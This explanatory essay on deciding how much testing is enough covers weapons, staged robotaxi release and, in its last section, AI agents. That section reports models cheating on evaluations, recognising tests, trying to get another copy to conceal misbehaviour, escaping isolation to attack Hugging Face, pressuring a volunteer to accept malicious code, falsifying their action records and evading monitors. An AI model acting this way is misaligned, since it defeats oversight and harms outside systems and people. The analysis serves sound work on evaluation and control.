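Whether to field a weapon now or test it first can depend on how long the fighting will last. Suppose a new weapon has an 80% chance of working, which would save ten soldiers a month, and a 20% chance of having a fault that makes it fire on its own side, which would cause 30 extra deaths a month. Fielding it now saves an average of two soldiers a month. A one-month test that reliably exposes the fault gives up those two. Afterwards the army fields the weapon only if it works, which saves an average of eight a month. Testing first saves more soldiers on average if the fighting lasts longer than about 40 days.

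Fielding the weapon at once would still be better if commanders noticed the fault in the first month and withdrew it. But armies don't always act on what they learn, as Patriot's long-standing identification problem showed.

Competition is therefore a good reason to drop slow tests that are unlikely to change the decision, but not to skip a quick test that could change it, such as a few mock helicopter attacks on the Sergeant York before production.

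## Releasing in stages and retesting after changes

In a *staged release*, the company fields its vehicles in steps of increasing scale or difficulty, and takes each step only if the results of the previous one were good enough. Street use provides some evidence that a test track can't, such as how residents change their behaviour once the vehicles arrive. Children, for example, may discover that a vehicle always stops for them and make a game of it.

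The delivery company might plan six stages. The last column assumes a hidden fault that raises the vehicles' rate to 5 injury crashes per million miles, five times the limit.

| Stage | Vehicles | Conditions | Supervision | Miles | Injury crashes to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Dry, daylight | An attendant follows each vehicle | 20,000 (40 days) | 0.1 |
| 2 | 5 | Dry, daylight | Remote staff | 30,000 (60 days) | 0.15 |
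| 3 | 20 | Dry, daylight | Remote staff | 100,000 (50 days) | 0.5 |
| 4 | 20 | Adds dry nights and daytime rain | Remote staff | 200,000 (100 days) | 1 |
| 5 | 20 | Adds rain at night | Remote staff | 650,000 (325 days) | 3.25 |
| 6 | 200, in ten districts | As in stage 5 | Remote staff | 20,000 a day | 1 every 10 days |

At that rate, 20 vehicles have an injury crash about every 100 days and 200 vehicles have one every 10 days. A small fleet therefore has fewer crashes while people work out what went wrong. If an investigation takes 30 days and the vehicles keep running, the expected number of further injury crashes is 0.3 for the small fleet and 3 for the large one. A small fleet doesn't reduce the number of crashes it takes to recognise a bad rate, because that depends on miles.

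Each of the first four steps changes only one thing (the supervision, the number of vehicles or the conditions), so that the company can tell what caused a bad result. The last step changes two, adding new streets as well as more vehicles, so each new district should start with a few vehicles of its own.

A *gate* is the set of results the fleet needs before it can move to the next stage. To leave stage 3, the fleet might have to complete it without touching a pedestrian or cyclist, blocking a lane for more than five minutes, or braking hard more often than before. The company should write these limits down before the stage begins. Otherwise, managers with 180 vehicles waiting in a depot will be tempted to explain away a bad month.

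Passing a gate with a few vehicles may also reveal little about how a larger fleet would perform. In the power cut described earlier, five vehicles would send the remote worker about 1.1 requests a minute, and the worker can answer two. Twenty vehicles would overwhelm the same worker, so the company needs a drill with all 20 before stage 3.

### Warning events

With the hidden fault, the fleet still has a 61% chance of finishing stage 3 without an injury crash, so it would usually pass a gate based only on injuries.

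The company therefore needs to count something more common than injury crashes. Suppose that in stage 1 the vehicles brake at their full 4 m/s² for a real hazard once every 500 miles, after staff have checked the recordings and excluded stops for plastic bags and steam. That is 400 hard stops for every injury crash, even with the fault. A fleet of 20 would make about 28 a week.

The company could halt expansion after any week with 42 or more hard-braking events. Chance alone would produce such a week about once every two and a half years. If a bad update doubled the rate of hard braking, there would be about a 98% chance of reaching 42 events in the first week. Even a fleet that averages 5 injury crashes per million miles would have only a 7% chance of having one that week.

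The starting rate is uncertain because Stage 1 would supply only about 40 hard stops. The true rate could easily be 30% higher or lower, so the company should recalculate the limit as the miles build up.

### How well hard braking predicts crashes

This assumes that more hard braking means more crashes, which the largest study of drivers supports. Cai, Yazdi and colleagues (2021), in *The association between crashes and safety-critical events*, used records from 31,828 truck drivers covering about 2.3 billion miles. Each extra hard brake per 10,000 miles was associated with 8.1% more crashes per mile. The association was stronger for rarer and more serious warnings, with 22% more crashes for each extra intervention by the truck's collision-mitigation system and 50% more for each by its stability control.

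Roads with more hard braking also have more crashes, but the strength of the link varies greatly. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared braking data from Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in two US states. The model's coefficient for hard braking was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the model uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a road with twice as much hard braking has about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1% more in California. *Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk* found about 1% more crashes for each extra harsh-braking event on a one-mile stretch of interstate in New Jersey.

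If the delivery vehicles went from 20 hard stops per 10,000 miles to 40, the truck figure would imply nearly five times as many crashes (1.081 to the power 20), while the Californian figure would imply almost no change. Neither figure is a forecast for the fleet, because the truck study compares people who drive differently and the road studies compare places, while the company wants to compare two versions of its software.

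*Do elevated gravitational-force events while driving predict crashes and near crashes*, a study closer to the company's purpose, followed 42 newly licensed teenagers for 18 months. Drivers who braked or swerved hard more often had a higher risk of a crash or near crash in the following month, and the rates of hard maneuvers and of these events had a correlation of 0.60. But near crashes usually involve hard braking or swerving, so some of that correlation comes from counting similar things twice.

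Knipling, in *Naturalistic Driving Events*, objects that warning events and serious crashes have different causes. He cites a study of 100 cars in which near crashes and crashes had a correlation of 0.99 for weather but only 0.18 for the events that triggered them, such as an object in the road. Drivers reacted to the danger in 95% of near crashes but only 66% of crashes.

That last comparison matters most for the delivery company. A vehicle that never detects a child doesn't brake, so it adds nothing to the count of hard stops. The company also needs to use software other than the vehicle's own to search its recordings for people the vehicle passed too closely or detected too late. Knipling does accept a narrower use of hard braking, as a proxy for forward collisions in traffic.

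Near misses have the same limitation when testers measure them by *time to collision*, the time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) concludes that such measures are reliable for ranking events by severity but not for estimating absolute risk, because many encounters with a time to collision under 1.5 seconds end safely.

So a rise in warning events is a good reason to stop and investigate, but a low count can't replace the million miles. Engineers could also easily make the vehicle slower to brake, as Uber did before the crash in Tempe, which would lower the weekly count but make the vehicle more dangerous.

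### Waymo's readiness review

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's release gates. The company's review uses twelve criteria, which fall roughly into four groups.

| Group | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| Crashes | Tests of collision avoidance, predicted crash rates, situations that could cause severe injury, and behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
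| Other driving | Road rules, and improper stops or stranded cars |
| Design | Hazard analysis, checks on each requirement, and cybersecurity |
| Known problems | The worst plausible harm from each bug, unresolved risks, and monitoring in service |

Waymo predicts crash rates before release by replaying old recordings with the new software, or by having the software drive with a person supervising. If the supervisor takes over, engineers simulate what would have happened without the takeover. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that the company wanted both the scale of replays and the credibility of real driving.

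The person responsible for each method writes a report. A committee of senior leaders turns the reports into a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides whether to release the software. The board also stages the release by setting its conditions, period and maximum mileage, and by dividing that mileage among cities. The mileage cap limits the harm if the predictions are wrong. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) adds that the same analysis applies to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles.

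No single criterion automatically blocks a Waymo release, so a lot is left to judgement. Individual events have blocked releases, and others have led Waymo to restrict a service already running. Waymo sets its targets before each review, which is good practice, but the paper leaves out the numbers and everyone who decides works for Waymo, so outsiders can't check whether a given release met its targets.

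### Zoox's single number

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had less driving to rely on. Its robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can take over. In Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), vice-president Qi Hommes says the company needed an approach based more on analysis and simulation than on "just driving a lot of miles".

Zoox (2026) adds up the estimated risk from the driving software, the vehicle and the operation of the fleet, including mistakes by remote staff. It reports the total as miles per collision, per injury and per death. The company updates the estimate before any safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operations, and makes the change only if the new estimate meets its targets. People also test new software in converted ordinary cars before it controls an empty robotaxi.

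Favarò and colleagues at Waymo write that a fully quantitative total of risks from such different sources "is not currently achievable", and they combine their criteria by judgement. It is easier to hold Zoox to its number than to hold a company to a judgement, provided that people can see the number. But a single total can hide a bad estimate of a rare event. Zoox partly concedes this by separately requiring its robotaxi to do at least as well as a normal human driver in a set of rare emergencies.

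Zoox began with a small fleet and compared its real results with its predictions. Hommes says that 3 million miles now give "quite a high confidence" in those predictions. That is plausible for collisions, which are common enough to check. But at the national rate used by Kalra and Paddock, about 0.03 deaths would be expected over 3 million miles of human driving, so Zoox's estimate for deaths still depends almost entirely on its model.

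Zoox aims to be "significantly safer" than human drivers, but The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out that the company publishes neither how much safer nor the fleet's current figure. Three weeks before the article, Zoox recalled its whole fleet of 105 because one vehicle missed thick smoke in Las Vegas and drove into the scene of a fire. One such incident barely affects an average, so it doesn't refute the overall safety figure, but it shows that the fleet needs other release criteria as well.

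Quartz (2026) reports that the federal exemption for vehicles without driver's controls lets Zoox field up to 2,500 of them a year for two years. Its fleet of 105 is far below that cap, so the company decides almost entirely for itself how fast to expand.

### Fielding the least dangerous ability first

The Institute for Defense Analyses proposed a version of staged release for military systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate well. Porter, Bieber and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, compare such a system to a newly qualified doctor, who does simple tasks under supervision before attempting brain surgery alone. Their example is an aircraft with several roles:

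1. The developers build all of its abilities, but testers certify it only for reconnaissance.
2. On real missions, the aircraft records what it would have done if it had permission to attack enemy equipment electronically. It does not carry out these "shadow" decisions.
3. Evaluators compare the recorded decisions with what a competent operator would have done.
4. If the decisions are good, the aircraft may make electronic attacks, but a person must approve each one.
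5. Testers reduce the supervision as the record improves, and the aircraft starts to record decisions about the next, riskier ability.

Soldiers get something useful early, and the testers get realistic evidence about the dangerous abilities without using them. The method works only if the aircraft records its own inputs and decisions in detail, so the designers have to build in that recording from the start.

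The delivery company could also use shadow decisions, by running new driving software on each vehicle while the old software stays in control. Suppose the new version would have pulled out ahead of a cyclist and the old one waited. The recording would show that the two versions disagreed, but not whether the cyclist would have braked. Shadow decisions show what the software would do first much better than what would happen next, so the company still needs simulation and a supervised stage afterwards.

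### How California pulled Cruise back

The history of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, shows why a staged release also needs a rule for scaling back. On 10 August 2023, California allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, one of its cars collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

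On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and service. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the state had moved it back to an earlier stage. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide.

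A count of injury crashes would have included the October crash as one event that a human driver started. More importantly, the car had moved with a person underneath it, a fault that could recur after any similar collision. The delivery company's rule should therefore require a response to certain kinds of event after a single occurrence, whatever the weekly totals are.

The department also accused Cruise of not showing it the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise disputed this. An investigation it commissioned later found that its staff had tried to play the full video over a poor connection but had not pointed out the dragging. Regulators can't enforce a rule for pulling back after an incident if the company chooses what evidence of the incident they see, so direct access to the recordings would help.

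Scaling back a deployment can turn out to be permanent. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a crash and resumed some supervised driving, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The delivery company should decide in advance who can order a retreat for its own fleet, and let the remote worker on duty do it without asking a manager. It should also keep the last approved software ready to reinstall. If the old version has the same fault, the vehicles should go back to the depot.

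### Which old results still count

Test results and miles driven before a change are still valid evidence if the change couldn't have affected them. Waymo similarly uses driving data from earlier versions that remain "behaviorally relevant", alongside tests of the new version.

| Change | Evidence that probably still counts | What the company repeats |
|---|---|---|
| New brake pads | Tests of whether the vehicle detects people | Stopping distances in dry and wet weather, and the monitor's settings |
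| Retrained pedestrian detector | Brake measurements and the proof about the monitor | All pedestrian tests, and the matched runs in simulation and on the track |
| One remote worker for two fleets instead of one | Tests of a single vehicle | The power-cut drill |

A *regression test* checks that the new version still does something the old version did correctly. The company can't repeat every test every three months, so it starts with those connected to the changed part, then tests every failure it has previously repaired and every scenario that could kill someone.

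Those choices depend on guessing what the update might have affected. Replaying recorded encounters with the new software partly checks that guess. The fleet has about 90,000 encounters in a quarter, and 100 computers can replay them all in under eight hours if each lasts 30 seconds. If the new software chooses a noticeably different speed or path in 900 of them, staff can examine those 900 and move track tests to the situations where the differences cluster. Replays can't show how pedestrians would react to what the new software does.

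The company should also rerun a random sample of the tests that the previous version passed. If 300 runs produce no failures, the company can be 95% confident that the update has broken fewer than 1% of them. The 300 runs take 50 hours on the track.

### Why a small repair can spread

In a conventional program, engineers can often show that the code for the parcel lock never interacts with the code for the brakes. A neural network has no such boundary, because the same learned numbers help produce many different answers.

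Imagine a very simple detector that brakes when a score reaches 1. The score is

contrast × a + movement × b

and training has set both a and b to 1. A plastic bag with a contrast of 0.3 and movement of 0.8 scores 1.1, so the vehicle brakes for it needlessly. A child in the dark, with a contrast of 0.2 and movement of 0.9, also scores 1.1. To stop the needless braking, the engineers retrain the detector with more pictures of bags, and b falls to 0.8. The bag now scores 0.94 and the vehicle drives on. The child scores 0.92, and the vehicle drives on then too.

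Nobody changed anything labelled "child". The problem is easy to see here because there are only two numbers, but a real network may have millions. Porter and colleagues warn that adding training data gives little guarantee of fixing a bad decision and may disrupt behaviour that was stable. They recommend building systems from separate modules and note that testers may have to recheck abilities already certified if a change affects the decisions behind them.

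Because regression tests can miss such effects, the company should release the update in stages. It could install the new version on two vehicles for a few days and then on ten, while the other ten keep the old one. In two weeks each half of the fleet drives 14,000 miles and should have about 28 hard stops. If the updated half has 56, the difference is about three times what chance would typically produce. Weather and school holidays can't explain the difference, because they were the same for both halves.

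### People who never agreed to the test

Every stage carried out on the street exposes people to risk who didn't volunteer. This differs from medical training, where a patient can usually refuse treatment by a trainee doctor, and from drug trials, which a patient can decline to join. A pedestrian can avoid the delivery vehicles only by avoiding the street. Patients may also benefit from the treatment they receive, whereas a pedestrian may never use the delivery service.

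People already share the road with learner drivers without having agreed to it, but a learner's mistakes affect one car at a time, while a bad update can put the same mistake into every vehicle overnight. Keeping the vehicles off the street may also leave pedestrians at greater risk from the vans, and they didn't consent to that risk either, but in the first stages nobody yet knows whether the vehicles are safer.

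The most practical reply is that no road user gets individual consent from everyone else, so communities decide through elected bodies what to allow. A council can consent to a risk on residents' behalf only if it knows what it is approving, so the company has to give it a figure for that risk. When Zoox received its federal exemption, Peter Kurdock of the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety complained, in ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), that "there really was no data behind the promises".

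The objection rules out using the street to find faults that a track would have revealed, but it still allows staged release. It also gives the council good reason to demand published criteria for moving to each new stage, prompt compensation for anyone hurt, and the power to stop the trial. The choice of the first streets also matters, because the road outside a care home may have the quietest traffic in the district but the pedestrians least able to get out of the way.

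## Testing software agents on open computer systems

Suppose the delivery company also uses an AI agent to maintain its dispatch software. The agent runs on a language model, a neural network trained to produce text and computer commands. Each night it reads the list of faults, searches the web for solutions, edits the code and runs it. The company again has to decide how much testing is enough, but this time it can't list the situations the agent will meet. The agent may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, and a realistic trial may cause damage on other people's computers.

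### An operating domain without an edge

The agent is meant to work on one collection of code and one mapping service, but if it chooses among 20 commands at each of ten steps, there are more than ten trillion possible sequences. The effect of each command also depends on the files it acts on, on web pages that strangers can change, and on what customers type into the box for delivery instructions. Most customers will type something like "leave it with the neighbour", but one could type an instruction to the agent.

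Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers usually argue a system is safe under stated conditions and for its intended use, and leave out deliberate attacks. Web access undermines this approach because anyone who can edit a page the agent reads can change its conditions, and some people will do so to attack it. Long argues that it is unclear how to apply the usual methods to advanced AI, or whether they work there.

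The company can restore some limits by giving the agent only a copy of the code, with no web access and no text from customers. It could then list most of the conditions and test them in pairs, as it does for the vehicles. The agent would be less useful, though, and an engineer would have to look up whatever it could no longer find.

### Three scores for the same model

Even when the tasks are fixed, testers may not know how to score them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had this problem with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). It wanted to measure the model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

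The model often cheated. In some runs it exploited flaws in the test environment to reveal hidden tests, and in one task it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

| How METR counts runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
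| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. To see how the scoring rule can matter so much, suppose an agent attempts ten two-day tasks, solving four honestly, cheating on four and failing two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% if the testers discard the runs with cheating. Two-day tasks are beyond the agent's time horizon only if cheating counts as failure.

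An agent probably cheats most on tasks it can't solve, so discarding the runs in which it cheated leaves an easier set of tasks. How to count those runs depends on what the result is meant to show. If a company wants to know how much honest work it will get from the agent, it should count cheating as failure. When deciding what access to give the agent, it should count cheating separately, because finding a flaw in a test environment takes skill that the agent could use elsewhere.

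METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI, that the model was not far ahead of others and could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion is reasonable, but the outside evaluator relied partly on the developer's own measurements to reach it.

### When a model recognises the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because engineers had deliberately written software that detected a test and reduced pollution only while it lasted. A language model can also come to behave differently under test, even if nobody intended it to, and invented company names or oddly tidy files may be enough to reveal that it is being tested.

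In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a large experiment called *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to reason about written rules against deception before acting, then counted "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%.

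The models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them, so they couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

Suppose the dispatch agent exceeds its permissions in 5% of jobs that look real and in 0.1% of jobs that look like tests. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, the company will measure a rate of about 0.6%, less than an eighth of the rate in ordinary use. The company could compare runs in which the agent mentions a test in its reasoning with runs in which it doesn't, but this would miss cases where the agent recognises a test but doesn't write that down.

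In June 2026 METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI had also shared incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that so much of this was visible, since it suggested that testers would notice worse behaviour too. If a later model seemed much better behaved, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection. METR added that ordinary tests before release cannot settle whether this has happened, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

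Agents that recognise they are being tested don't always behave better. In July 2026, agents broke into another company's computers while reasoning about how an automated scorer would mark them.

### Two trials that reached real systems

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It meant the agents to work separately, without internet access, but they found ways to communicate and get online. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes the attack in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, also investigated. They counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt,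 *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

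| | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents found a way around the block | Allowed, so that agents could download tools |
| Safeguards used in public products | Not applied | Cyber filters switched off |
| Problem with the tasks | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 | Some instructions wrongly implied that there was no permitted solution |
| Monitoring | The monitors used for other work did not cover these tests | General security monitoring only |
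| Discovery | OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began | An alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, with containment about an hour later |

### What went wrong with the trials

The unsolved tasks made up 22% of OpenAI's test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack. Such tasks resemble the pedestrian who steps out ten metres in front of a vehicle, because even a good system can't succeed. But an agent can still stop and report that the task looks impossible. Testers should count that as a pass, and OpenAI now plans to reward it in training. Impossible tasks don't explain all of the agents' violations, since some of AISI's agents exceeded the limits even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

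Both organisations had good reason to remove safeguards, because they wanted to know what the models could do. A filter that blocks an attack also hides the model's ability to carry it out. But a test without safeguards can't show how often the finished product would misbehave. OpenAI later found that its ordinary product set-up reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. Testers therefore need separate trials for ability and for behaviour in use, with the strongest containment for the trial that has the fewest safeguards.

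OpenAI's monitors, which read an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, were already in use on other work. The company estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related incident in early July didn't know what this meant, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

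The agents also influenced one another, which the usual failure-rate calculation doesn't account for. Suppose 20,000 agents each have a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. About two will get out if they all work separately, but hundreds may follow if those two can tell the others how they did it. Wijk and colleagues found that of 533 agents active while the attack was gathering pace, more than 90% quickly joined it. Testing one agent at a time would not have predicted this, just as testing one delivery vehicle couldn't predict what 20 would do in a power cut.

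AISI's results have the same weakness as a measurement.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, from the developer Anthropic | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 exceeded its limits in 21% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. These figures are not reliable estimates of how often each model does so in general, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI warns that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents treated the situation as fictional.

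Investigators can't fully trust the records either. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. A tester should keep records where the agent can't change them. The investigators also had only six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information, and their investigation didn't cover the earlier training incidents.

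There were other incidents besides the one in July. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards

Aircraft engineers set the amount of checking by how much harm a failure could do, while AI developers set it mainly by how capable a model is. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks ability in three areas: biological and chemical work, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could create new routes, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during its development.

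Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies in the industry.

Most of the July attack came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule about release would not have prevented it. In August OpenAI determined that its newer Astra models might have Critical cyber capability. It applied its strictest security rules to them and kept many training and testing jobs paused until they complied. That month, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules.

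Thresholds also work only if someone can measure capability. If a developer had set a threshold at a time horizon of 100 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have fallen well below or far above it, depending on how the developer scored the model's cheating.

### What outside evaluators can check

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its post. METR says this did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

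In October 2026 METR and Redwood, two outside groups, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

METR also wants independent investigations after incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months. The UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress has outpaced several risk management practices and that risk now arises during development itself. The institute hopes its advice will lead to formal standards, but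 it isn't trying to impose requirements.

### A safety case before training continues

On 20 September a configuration error gave an OpenAI research model limited internet access during training. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Before resuming on 1 October, OpenAI cut off internet access and had teams of its own agents try to break out.

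During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documents before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

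The proposal addresses many of the July failures. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists tamper-proof records, live monitoring, and checks on whether models recognise tests, with limits that would block a run. It notes that the proposal doesn't cover use inside the company or by customers. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers would each have a veto, and that a run would pause automatically if nobody answered a serious alert in time.

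Several vetoes are better than one, but these managers all work for the company that wants to finish the run. The proposal would be stronger if an outside reviewer had a veto too.

By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. It also described a control that can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order. In that time, a thousand agents that each issue one command a second could issue 35,000 more commands, so the control can't replace a barrier that blocks dangerous commands in advance.

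### A model that failed its internal tests

At the end of September, OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

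It made sense to compare the new model with the previous version. OpenAI could see that the new model did worse on the same tests without knowing how often an agent misbehaves across every possible task. The decision shows that the tests were hard enough for a model to fail. But the interview gives no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how bad the result was or whether a slightly better one would have passed.

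### What carries over from vehicles

The delivery company can limit its agent's permissions by running it on a separate machine, giving it a copy of the code, and allowing connections only to approved addresses. Like the vehicle's run-time monitor, these limits don't require anyone to understand the model. But unlike the vehicle's driving software, an agent may look for flaws in its limits. If a flaw appears in one request in a billion, random testing needs about three billion requests for a 95% chance of triggering it, while an agent that can read the code might find it in an afternoon. The company therefore needs several barriers that don't share the same software, and backups the agent can't reach.

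In fault seeding, the company can put a fake password among the agent's files and check whether the agent uses it and whether the monitor detects this. The agent may recognise the password as a trap, though. OpenAI ran a similar test after a long-running model misbehaved in limited internal use, replaying earlier failures with a new monitor in place. The monitor caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be minor. But engineers had studied that kind of failure while building the monitor, so new cases would be a harder test.

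**Staged access.** The company's agent might begin by suggesting changes, then edit a copy of the code, and finally edit the live version with an engineer's approval. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, from isolated research to use by staff and then by customers, with a safety review before each move.

Staff use can reveal faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff found such faults in the long-running model, so the company paused access and restored it only in part. OpenAI also found that improving results on tests built from those incidents made the model safer in use. It published this account on 20 July, the day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. For agents, the first stage therefore has to include the tests themselves.

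Failure rates carry over badly to software agents on open computer systems. If an agent completes 3,000 test jobs without a serious failure, a developer can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 jobs of the same kind. If customers run ten million jobs a day, that limit still allows 10,000 serious failures daily. Customers' jobs will also differ from the test jobs, and they will change when someone connects a new tool. Estimates of unseen situations fail too, because they assume that future jobs come from the same source as past ones.

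A failure rate can still be useful for a narrow agent. If the dispatch agent does the same 30 jobs every night, the company can measure how often each one fails, and repeat the measurements when the model, tools or permissions change.

### Slower release and the cost of delay

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that even a safety case checked by outside auditors would restrain companies too little. Nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe, so people will dispute whether a model is safe while the pressure to continue is strong. He also points out that thieves could steal a model or the method for building it even if the company never released it. He would rather slow development now, for example by making companies wait six months after building a model before using it for AI research.

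One of his objections is that if a bad result can stop a release, a developer has a reason to avoid the trials most likely to produce one. Regulators could reduce that temptation by requiring every developer to run a minimum set of difficult trials.

Westover concedes that a pause could last too long, delay benefits and let an adversary build powerful AI first. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cites what it lost by pausing in September as a reason for common standards, so that careful developers don't lose ground to others. Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for new models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), and says the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

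On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers show adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross an agreed level of capability. It would measure capability partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that gives each correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that developers can't easily compare their figures and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't measure behaviour, so developers can use it to decide when to test more but not whether a model has passed.

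Delaying a release does less harm when the previous model stays available, because users lose only the improvement, and more when the new model would do something valuable that the old one can't. During the September pause, for instance, OpenAI's agents found a serious flaw in a widely used data-compression tool, and its maintainers have since released corrected versions. OpenAI got this benefit of capable agents from a contained test, without having to release the model first.

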